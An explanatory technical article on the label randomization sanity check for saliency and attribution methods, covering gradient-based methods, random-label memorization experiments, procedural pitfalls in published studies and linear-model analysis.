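# The label randomization test for saliency and attribution methods

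## The question the test asks and the saliency methods it examines

The label randomization test checks methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. It compares a method's explanations for a network trained on correctly labelled data with its explanations for a second network of the same design, trained on the same data with the labels randomly shuffled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and illustrated it with CT scans. Suppose one network learns to assign diagnoses to scans, a second is trained after the diagnoses are randomly shuffled among the scans, and an explanation method marks the parts of each scan that mattered to each network. If the marks are the same for both networks, the method did not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis, because the shuffled data contained no such relation.

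### Classifiers, class scores and saliency maps

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as pixel brightnesses, and returns one number for each of $C$ possible classes. The number $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ is the class score, or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A further step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

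Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attribution methods usually work on the score. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used scores to generate images typical of a class.

The classifier contains many adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training on examples. Each example has a training label, the class that a person or a record has assigned to it, such as a diagnosis for a scan. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the classifier gives the labelled class the highest score. The labels are the classifier's only source of information about which scans go with which diagnoses, and the test destroys this information.

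An attribution method takes a trained network, one input and one class, and scores each input feature for its contribution to the output. These scores form a saliency map when arranged in the shape of the image. Saliency maps are usually shown as heatmaps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colour scheme, in which red marks features that raise the class score and blue marks features that lower it.

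There is no known correct answer to check a saliency map against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that dividing one prediction among $d$ features is a problem with $d$ unknowns and infinitely many solutions. A randomization test avoids the need for a correct answer by changing something known, here the labels, and checking whether the map changes.

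### The attribution methods

The simplest method in the 2018 experiments is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient measures how fast the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear score, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. They took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels at each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues keep the sign in their definition and examine maps with and without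 it.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of what setting the input to zero would do to the output. The maps tend to look sharper than plain gradients, though some of the sharpness may belong to the photograph. As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed, a black and white edge in the image can put an edge into the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero can never show up at all: if zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background stays blank in the map of a classifier that recognizes the ball correctly.

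Both methods rely on the gradient at a single point, and that gradient can vanish where a feature has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit found in most image networks, passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the function rises from 0 to 1. It is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and $x$ gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

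$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which equals the rise in the function. In general, the scores of all features add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

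SmoothGrad deals with noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can fluctuate strongly between images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the maps of many slightly disturbed copies of the input:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + \varepsilon_1) + E(x + \varepsilon_2) + \dots + E(x + \varepsilon_N)}{N}$$

Here $E$ can be any of the other methods, $N$ is the number of copies, and each $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero. A noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well in their experiments, and more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement.

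Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU that received a positive number on the forward pass lets the backward signal through, and a ReLU that received a negative number blocks it. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition: the backward signal must itself be positive. If $z$ is the number that entered the ReLU and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the unit passes down

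$$R' = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting pictures are crisp. They are also no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge when they call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. Wang and colleagues add that the method cannot identify features with a negative influence on the output.

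Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records the response of filter $k$ at each position $(i,j)$ in a grid $A^k$, called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, and use the averages as weights:

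$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The outer ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class's score. In VGG and AlexNet, two widely used image networks, the result is a 14 by 14 grid. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two to get the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation and the class-specific location of Grad-CAM.

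### A linear model with two features

A linear model makes the differences easy to see. Ancona and colleagues use one that forecasts the capital two investments will produce in ten years, $f(x) = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If someone puts 1,000 into the first investment and 50 into the second, the forecast is 1,550.

The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$ regardless of the sums invested. SmoothGrad gives the same result because averaging a constant doesn't change it. Gradient times input gives $(1050, 500)$, the amount that each investment contributes to the total. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, which describes how the output responds to tiny changes, and contrast it with global attributions, which measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. The second investment matters more when judged by the gradient and the first when judged by contribution to this total, and both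 rankings are correct.

For Integrated Gradients the calculation is short. The gradient of a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ equals $w$ at every point of the path, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

With a baseline of zero this is again $(1050, 500)$. With a baseline of $(500, 50)$ it is $(525, 0)$, because the second investment equals its baseline value and so gets a score of zero. Adebayo and colleagues print the result with an extra factor of one half, as $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$. This is an error caused by a stray $\alpha$ under the integral, and it violates completeness. The halved scores of 525 and 250 add up to 775, but the forecast rises by 1,550 between the zero baseline and the input. The error does not affect their argument, since halving every score leaves the pattern of a map unchanged.

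Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM are not part of this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues treat both as undefined for the linear model, which has no ReLUs or convolutional feature maps.

Training on different labels might change the weights from $(1.05, 10)$ to $(-3, 2)$. The gradient changes with them, and its larger entry in absolute size is now the first instead of the second. Gradient times input becomes $(-3000, 100)$. Its first entry has changed sign, but the first feature still ranks above the second in absolute size because its input value is 1,000 and the second's is only 50. Part of a map can therefore stay the same when the model changes completely, because the input has not changed.

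### The test and its companion

The label randomization test, also called the data randomization test, compares two networks of the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and one on permuted labels. Permuting the training labels keeps the number of examples in each class but makes each example's label independent of its content. Training continues until the second network fits the permuted labels; Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. The network can reach this only by memorizing the labels, because no pattern shared across examples could predict them. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that deep networks do this easily. The test then measures how similar a method's maps from the two networks are for the same test inputs. If the maps depend on the relation between inputs and labels, they should differ substantially.

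Adebayo and colleagues presented the label randomization test at the NeurIPS conference together with the model parameter randomization test. The second test replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the saliency maps before and after. It can randomize all the weights at once, in a cascade from the output layer down to the input, or one layer at a time. It requires no retraining and doesn't change the labels. Both tests adapt the statistical idea of comparing a natural experiment with an artificially randomized one.

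Parameter randomization compares a trained network with a partly or wholly untrained one, while label randomization compares two trained networks, one trained on the true labels and one on random labels. This makes label randomization the more direct check on whether maps reflect what a network learned from the labels. An edge detector fails both tests because it doesn't use the network, so its map of a given image never changes. But a method could pass the parameter test and fail the label test. Suppose its maps depended only on simple filters in a network's first layer, and training produced much the same filters whatever the labels. The maps would change when random numbers replaced the filters, but they would hardly differ between the true-label and random-label networks, since both would have the filters.

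Adebayo and colleagues interpret either result in terms of invariances, which are changes to the data or the model that leave a method's output unchanged. Every method has some invariances, and an invariance makes a method unsuitable only for tasks that require sensitivity to that change. For example, a doctor who wants to know how scans relate to diagnoses needs maps that depend on the diagnoses.

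### Other procedures under the same name

"Randomizing the labels" can refer to at least three different experiments, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

The 2018 test retrains a network on fully permuted labels. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) applies this test to a later method, Iterated Integrated Attributions. For each of 50,000 examples, the paper compares the map from a VGG-19 network trained on true labels with the map from the same architecture trained on permuted labels. With ten equally common classes, about one example in ten keeps its original label even after a full permutation. This happens by chance, and the labels as a whole carry no information about the images.

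A researcher could instead randomize only some of the labels, say 30 per cent, and retrain. The other 70 per cent would still be correct, so the network could learn the real relation between images and classes while memorizing the exceptions. Similar maps would then not count against the attribution method, because the original and retrained networks might be using the same features. Partial randomization therefore cannot replace the full test, but it can show how quickly maps deteriorate as labels get worse.

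The remaining procedure involves no training. It keeps the network and the input, asks the attribution method to explain a randomly chosen class in place of the predicted one, and compares the two maps. Researchers know this as the Random Logit metric. In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, the input is a temperature map, the classes are decades, and the metric compares the explanation for the predicted decade with the explanation for a random other one. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) gives a version based on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the map for the true class $y$ and the map for a random class $y_{\text{rand}}$:

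$$\text{RandLogit}(x) = \left|\rho\big(e(x; y),\, e(x; y_{\text{rand}})\big)\right|$$

The metric checks target specificity there, and low values are good. Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen this kind of failure with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two animals.

Class sensitivity and sensitivity to training labels are different properties. Suppose a classifier has two classes whose scores are always opposites, $S_2 = -S_1$. The gradient maps for the two classes are then exact negatives of each other, so their absolute correlation is 1 and the gradient gets the worst possible Random Logit value. Retraining on permuted labels could still change $S_1$, and both maps with it, drastically. Conversely, the maps of a network trained on random labels may differ sharply between classes, although the network has learned nothing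 true about any of them.

A study of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity from the scalp, shows how hard these procedures can be to tell apart in published papers. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve attribution methods on simulated signals, so they knew in advance which part of each signal was informative. They cite Adebayo and colleagues as the source of their approach and report that they re-computed the explanations "after independently randomizing the labels and the model weights". They do not describe retraining on the randomized labels or report a network's training accuracy on those labels. Where a method's explanations stayed similar, they conclude that the method is not class-specific.

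The citation suggests that the networks were retrained, but the conclusion about classes fits switching the target class in an unchanged network. The difference matters for the plain gradient. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal found that its maps were very similar after label randomization and advise caution in using it, whereas gradient maps changed substantially in the 2018 experiments. These findings conflict only if the EEG maps came from retrained networks, in which case the data or the similarity measures might explain the conflict. If the maps came from one network with the target class switched, the studies measured different things.

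## Training a network until it memorizes permuted labels

The label randomization test works only if the second network fits labels unrelated to the images. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016; presented at ICLR 2017) showed that standard image classifiers can do this without changes to their training settings.

### The experiments with random labels

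Zhang and colleagues used two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images in 10 classes, and ImageNet contains 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. They trained networks on the original data and on a copy that gave each image a randomly drawn class as its label. On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They also tried Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals between layers. Each of these networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, more than 20 for every training image.

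The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without regularization, which covers techniques meant to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, random labels | Held-out accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 100.0% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
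| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

All five networks also reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set when trained with the true labels. Training accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a network that recognizes the classes from one that has memorized the label of each training example.

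Random labels were harder to fit on ImageNet, where Inception V3, a full-size network, fitted 95.20 per cent of more than a million of them. It scored 0.11 per cent on held-out images, where guessing gives 0.1 per cent. With the true labels, the same network reached 99.53 per cent accuracy on the training images and 59.80 per cent on held-out images.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability $p$, by a random class. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, though more slowly as $p$ rose. The error on held-out images grew steadily with $p$ and reached 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing, only as $p$ approached 1. The networks learned the classes from the labels that remained correct and memorized the others.

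### The conclusions about generalization

These experiments were designed to find out why neural networks generalize, or do well on images they have never seen. For the Inception network, the gap between training and held-out accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Architecture, size and optimizer were the same in both cases, so an explanation of generalization based only on those factors can't account for the difference.

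One such explanation uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set $H$ of functions can match coin flips:

$$R(H) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{h \in H}\; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + s_2 h(x_2) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}\Big]$$

Each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $h(x_i)$ is a function's output for example $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over all sequences of flips. A low value of the measure guarantees a small gap between training and held-out performance. If the set contains a matching function for every possible sequence of flips, each product is 1, so the measure reaches its maximum of 1 and no longer limits the gap. Because the networks fitted random labels so easily, Zhang and colleagues expect a value close to 1 for them.

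Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorization does not require a large network. A two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can output any chosen number for each of $n$ different inputs with $d$ features. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, so that they have an order, and gives each input a ReLU that switches on just before it. The first input activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. The weights can then be set one after another, each correcting the output for its own input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, $2n + d$ is 102,352, less than a tenth of the weights in any network they trained. The proof guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit the labels.

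Regularization did not explain generalization either, because networks still generalized without it. Ease of training did not explain it, since random labels were also easy to fit. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could tell us "nothing at all" about performance on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) restated the work in *Communications of the ACM* as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, where they described it as a framework for "interrogating purported measures of generalization".

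Adebayo and colleagues credit the 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues as the inspiration for their label randomization test but say they use the procedure for "an entirely different purpose". Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what explains a network's accuracy, while Adebayo and colleagues used the memorizing network to examine attribution methods.

### Permuting the labels and keeping the rest fixed

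The first step is to permute the training labels once, before training, and save the result, so that every image has the same label each time the network sees it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the network's ability to eventually fit the labels to this consistency, since it starts to fit them only after several epochs, or passes through the training set. If the labels changed at every epoch, the network would have nothing to memorize, and with $C$ balanced classes it could do no better than give each class a probability of $1/C$. In an experiment in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018), reshuffling the labels partway through training forced the network to start over, although it memorized the later sets faster.

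The true-label and random-label networks should have the same architecture, optimizer and other settings, so that only the labels differ. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains images of clothing. They trained a perceptron and a small network with two convolutional layers, both with the Adam optimizer.

An architecture that learns true labels well may still be too small to memorize permuted ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of eight widths on fractions of CIFAR-10. Networks of very different widths could fit the true labels, but random labels required wider networks as the training set grew. The width needed rose roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images, so ten times as many images required a network about two and a half times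 as wide. A researcher whose network is too narrow has to choose a wider one and train it on both sets of labels. Memorizing also takes longer, and Attri and Guth estimate that large training sets require about 35 epochs for random labels and 10 for true ones.

### Regularization that can prevent memorization

Weight decay penalizes large weights. With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and both perceptrons still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered Inception V3's training accuracy on random labels from 95.20 to 87.81 per cent.

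Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. With both dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 reached 91.18 per cent training accuracy on ImageNet, more than with weight decay alone. It passed the 95 per cent threshold that Adebayo and colleagues later set for memorization only when Zhang and colleagues turned both off, and then only narrowly.

Data augmentation alters each image slightly every time the network sees it, for example by cropping or rotating it, so the network must attach the same arbitrary label to many versions of one image. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) notes that the earlier work on random labels did not use augmentation. The appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper contains an exception, in which Inception reached 99.93 per cent with random cropping and 99.28 per cent with flips and rotations. Both runs needed more epochs and a change to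 one default training setting.

Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out validation data stops improving. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks to identify what people were doing or feeling from fMRI brain scans. After a minimum of ten epochs, they normally stopped training once the validation loss had been worse than its previous best three times. They dropped this rule for their random-label networks, which it would probably have stopped too soon. Attri and Guth found that memorizing networks grow more confident about unseen images while their accuracy stays near chance. The usual loss function gives confident errors a higher loss than uncertain ones, so the validation loss rises as the network memorizes.

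If regularization has to be removed, it should be removed from both networks, or the maps might differ because of the regularization instead of the labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception's held-out accuracy with true labels fell only slightly without cropping and weight decay, from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet it fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent without any regularization, so the comparison would involve a considerably worse classifier than the one people use.

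### When to stop training

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, required more than 98 per cent training accuracy from an AlexNet trained on MNIST with permuted labels, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a threshold of 95 per cent. Thomas and colleagues set no threshold but trained for 1,000 epochs, ten times their usual maximum, and reported the accuracy the networks reached.

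The same threshold means different things for different numbers of classes, because a network gets some labels right by luck. Suppose it has memorized a share $m$ of the examples and guesses the rest. With $C$ balanced classes its training accuracy is

$$A = m + \frac{1-m}{C}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{A - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

An accuracy of 95 per cent corresponds to 94 per cent memorized with ten classes but only 90 per cent with two. Applied to the accuracies that Thomas and colleagues report, and assuming balanced classes, the formula gives these estimates:

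| fMRI task | Classes | Training accuracy | Estimated share memorized | Validation accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or social rejection | 2 | 94.9% | 90% | 55.3% | 50% |
| Movements | 5 | 76.0% | 70% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Working memory | 4 | 84.0% | 79% | 17.5% | 25% |

Thomas and colleagues write that all three networks memorized their labels, but none reached 95 per cent accuracy, and the movement network left almost a third of its examples unlearned. The networks were small, with three or four convolutional layers of four or eight filters each, and the chosen settings included dropout of 25 or 50 per cent. Either could have limited memorization. Dropout can also make the measured accuracy too low if it stays on during measurement. A researcher who trains to an accuracy threshold will notice such a shortfall during training and can still widen the network or remove the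 dropout, whereas one who trains for a fixed number of epochs will notice it only by checking the final accuracy.

### Checking accuracy on held-out images

The last step is to confirm that the random-label network performs at chance on held-out images. Its accuracy has to be measured against their true labels. Even a perfect classifier would score about $1/C$ against permuted labels, so chance accuracy on those would be uninformative.

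Some deviation from chance is normal. With $N$ held-out images and a chance accuracy of $1/C$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{C}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)}{N}}$$

For the 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the standard error at chance accuracy is 0.3 percentage points, and all the random-label results of Zhang and colleagues lie within about two standard errors of 10 per cent. Validation sets in brain imaging are far smaller, so a score of 17.5 per cent where chance is 25 per cent could be due to sampling error.

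### How much signal a partial randomization leaves

A full permutation leaves about $1/C$ of the labels correct when the classes are balanced, and more when they are unbalanced. If 90 per cent of scans are healthy and 10 per cent are not, a permutation leaves $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of the labels correct. The labels still provide no signal, because healthy and diseased scans are equally likely to be labelled "healthy". Chance accuracy is also higher, since always answering "healthy" is right 90 per cent of the time.

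Partial randomization is different. Suppose a researcher picks a share $p$ of the examples and gives each a class drawn at random, with the true class among the possibilities, as Zhang and colleagues did. The share of correct labels is then

$$(1-p) + \frac{p}{C} = 1 - p\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

Among the images of a given class, each wrong label appears on a share $p/C$ and the true label on a share $1-p+p/C$. The true label's lead of $1-p$ disappears only when $p = 1$, which is why held-out error in the CIFAR-10 experiments reached chance only at full corruption.

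A researcher could instead replace a share $q$ of the labels with wrong ones. The true class then keeps a share $1-q$, and each wrong class gets $q/(C-1)$. These shares are equal when $q = 1 - 1/C$, which is one half for two classes and nine tenths for ten.

| Procedure, balanced classes | Correct labels, 2 classes | Correct labels, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Permute all labels | 50%, no signal | 10%, no signal |
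| Reassign half at random | 75%, signal remains | 55%, signal remains |
| Change half to a wrong class | 50%, no signal | 50%, signal remains |

With two classes, changing more than half of the labels makes them informative about the true classes again, but inverted. If every label is wrong, the network can learn the true distinction perfectly and swap the class names.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of healthy eyes from photographs of eyes with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. For the label randomization test, they retrained the networks by "changing the labels of 50% of the samples". The wording matters because it could describe two different procedures. Taken literally, it means flipping half of the labels, which leaves no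 signal in a nearly balanced two-class task. But they also describe the labels as randomized. If they drew new labels at random for half of the images, about 75 per cent of all labels stayed correct, and the retrained networks could still have learned to recognize glaucoma.

Held-out accuracy would probably show whether a retrained network had learned from labels that were 75 per cent correct or was guessing, because the standard error at chance on the 148 test images is about 4 percentage points. Sigut and colleagues report test accuracies between 87 and 97 per cent for their 20 original networks, but none for the retrained ones. The literal reading is the more natural one, but it doesn't establish that the networks memorized anything. The original training used dropout and strong augmentation and kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. If the retraining used the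 same methods, all of them could have hindered memorization. With no signal in the labels, the choice of the best epoch would be close to arbitrary.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Sigut and colleagues started their glaucoma networks from ImageNet-trained weights instead of random ones. They trained new top layers for 200 epochs with the rest frozen, then trained nearly the whole network for another 250. This approach, called fine-tuning, is common where labelled images are scarce. The pretrained networks had already learned features, such as edge and texture detectors, from correct ImageNet labels, and permuting the glaucoma labels does not undo that training.

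Pretraining does not necessarily prevent memorization. In an experiment in *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding names in text, the language model DistilBERT began to overfit the wrong labels in its training data whether it started from pretrained or random weights. A fine-tuned network may therefore fit permuted labels while its early layers change little from pretraining. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that early layers contribute little to memorization. An extra output layer attached after a network's first layer predicted almost none of a set of random labels correctly, while output layers attached much deeper predicted many correctly.

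Training only the top layers is the extreme case. Whether they can memorize the labels depends on the features they receive. In the same paper, an output layer could not fit random labels from the features of a frozen, untrained network. But Zhang and colleagues note that even a linear model can fit any labelling if it has at least as many features as examples and the examples are linearly independent. The top layers alone may therefore memorize the labels of a few hundred medical images, in which case the true-label and random-label networks have the same features in every layer below.

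Training both networks from scratch avoids this overlap, but some architectures then perform poorly on the true labels. Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence*, ran the test on a vision transformer, an image network that usually needs very large training sets. Their original network had learned from the ImageNet-21k collection before they fine-tuned it on photographs of faces. If the network for randomized labels starts from the same pretrained weights, the test measures how maps depend on the fine-tuning labels, given the features learned in pretraining. A clean comparison starts both networks the same way, because if only the original is pretrained, the two differ in their pretraining as well as their labels.

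### Reading the accuracy figures

Researchers can detect most failures of the procedure by measuring the network's accuracy on the permuted training labels and on held-out images with their true labels.

| Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Chance | The network memorized the labels, as the test requires |
| Chance | Chance | Labels changed at every epoch, weight decay was too strong, or training stopped too early |
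| Between chance and 100% | Chance | Partial memorization, because of a small network, dropout or too few epochs |
| Near 100% | Above chance | Some signal remained, and the network memorized the exceptions |
| Near the share of labels left correct | Well above chance | The network learned the true classes and memorized little |
| Near 100% | Below chance, with two classes | More than half of the labels were flipped |

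If a paper gives only training accuracy, readers can easily mistake the fifth row for the third. In a two-class task with half of the labels reassigned at random, a training accuracy of 75 per cent could come from a network that has memorized half of its examples and guesses the rest, or from one that recognizes the true classes perfectly without having memorized any examples.

A fine-tuned network can fit every permuted label and score at chance on held-out images while its early layers stay almost unchanged from pretraining. Training and held-out accuracy therefore can't show whether pretrained features remain, so a report of the test also needs to state the starting weights and which layers were retrained.

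## What a network learns from random labels

Accuracy shows whether a network has memorized its labels, but not which features it uses to do so. Adebayo and colleagues write that a memorizing network fits the labels "without being able to exploit the original structure in the data", but permuting the labels destroys only the relation between images and labels. The images keep their edges, textures and the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. A good attribution method should give unrelated maps for the true-label and random-label networks if they have nothing in common, as a strict reading of Adebayo and colleagues implies. How different the maps should be therefore depends on how much a network learns from the images alone.

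### Least squares with permuted labels

A linear model allows an exact answer. Let the $n$ rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs, centred so that each feature averages zero, and let $y$ hold the labels as numbers. If no feature is a combination of the others, the weights that minimize the squared error are

$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

As in the investment example, these weights are also the model's gradient map.

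Under a random permutation, each example is equally likely to receive each label, so every entry of the permuted vector $y_\pi$ has the same mean $\bar{y}$. The entries are slightly negatively correlated, because an example that takes a high label leaves lower ones for the rest. If $s^2$ is the sample variance of the labels and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}[y_\pi] = \bar{y}\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \text{Cov}(y_\pi) = s^2\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)$$

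Centring makes $X^\top \mathbf{1}$ zero, so both terms with $\mathbf{1}$ vanish when $X^\top$ multiplies them. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = 0, \qquad \text{Cov}(w) = s^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1} = s^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

The weights average zero over permutations, so they contain no systematic trace of the true labels, but their spread depends on the inputs. With 100 examples, a label variance of 1 and two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, $X^\top X$ has diagonal entries 100 and 1, and the weights have standard deviations $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ and $1/\sqrt{1} = 1$. The feature that varies less typically gets a weight ten times as large. If the weights are treated as normally distributed, it has the larger weight in absolute value in about 94 per cent of permutations, although the signs of both weights are random.

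Correlations between features also affect the weights. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$, their weights have a correlation of $-\rho$. Two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9 would therefore usually get weights of opposite sign.

Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient map of a linear model with random weights is white noise, in which every pixel has an independent value of the same typical size. Weights fitted to permuted labels are also noise, but their distribution depends on the inputs, so their typical sizes can differ between features. Gradient times input can cancel these differences. In the example with two uncorrelated features, the typical weights are 0.1 and 1 and the typical feature values are 1 and 0.1, so both products have a typical size of 0.1.

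With $d$ features, least squares explains on average a share $d/(n-1)$ of the variance of permuted labels, which is 2 per cent here, so this model does not memorize the labels. It shows how fitting random labels affects the weights, but a model needs far more weights to memorize.

### A linear model that memorizes

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a toy example with six weights and four training examples. Each training example has one feature of its own, and all examples share a sixth feature whose sign matches the label. A fifth example, held out from training, also has the shared feature. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in proportion to the average of the training examples' gradients. The four gradients add up on the shared feature, so its weight grows four times as fast as the weight on each training example's own feature. The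 weights start at zero, and training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four individual ones.

Chatterjee and Zielinski contrast this with a dataset that lacks the shared feature, where gradient descent fits each example separately. Swapping two unequal labels in the original dataset has a similar effect:

| Training labels | Weights on the four individual features | Weight on the shared feature | Prediction for the held-out example (label −1) |
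|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| First two swapped | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models fit their four labels perfectly. After the swap, two examples pull the shared weight up and two pull it down, so it stays at zero and the model fits the labels using only the individual features. Adebayo and colleagues' claim holds here: the model can't use the one feature that predicts the label of a new example, so the gradient map changes.

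The inputs still constrain a model that memorizes random labels. For a linear model trained by gradient descent from zero, the covariance formula still holds, with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. Whatever the labels, the model gives no weight to directions in which the training inputs never vary.

Something similar happens in the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every image. If black is coded as zero, the gradient is zero for every first-layer weight attached to these pixels, so without weight decay those weights keep their random starting values. If two networks start with the same weights, these particular weights will still match after training, even if one network learned from true labels and the other from permuted ones.

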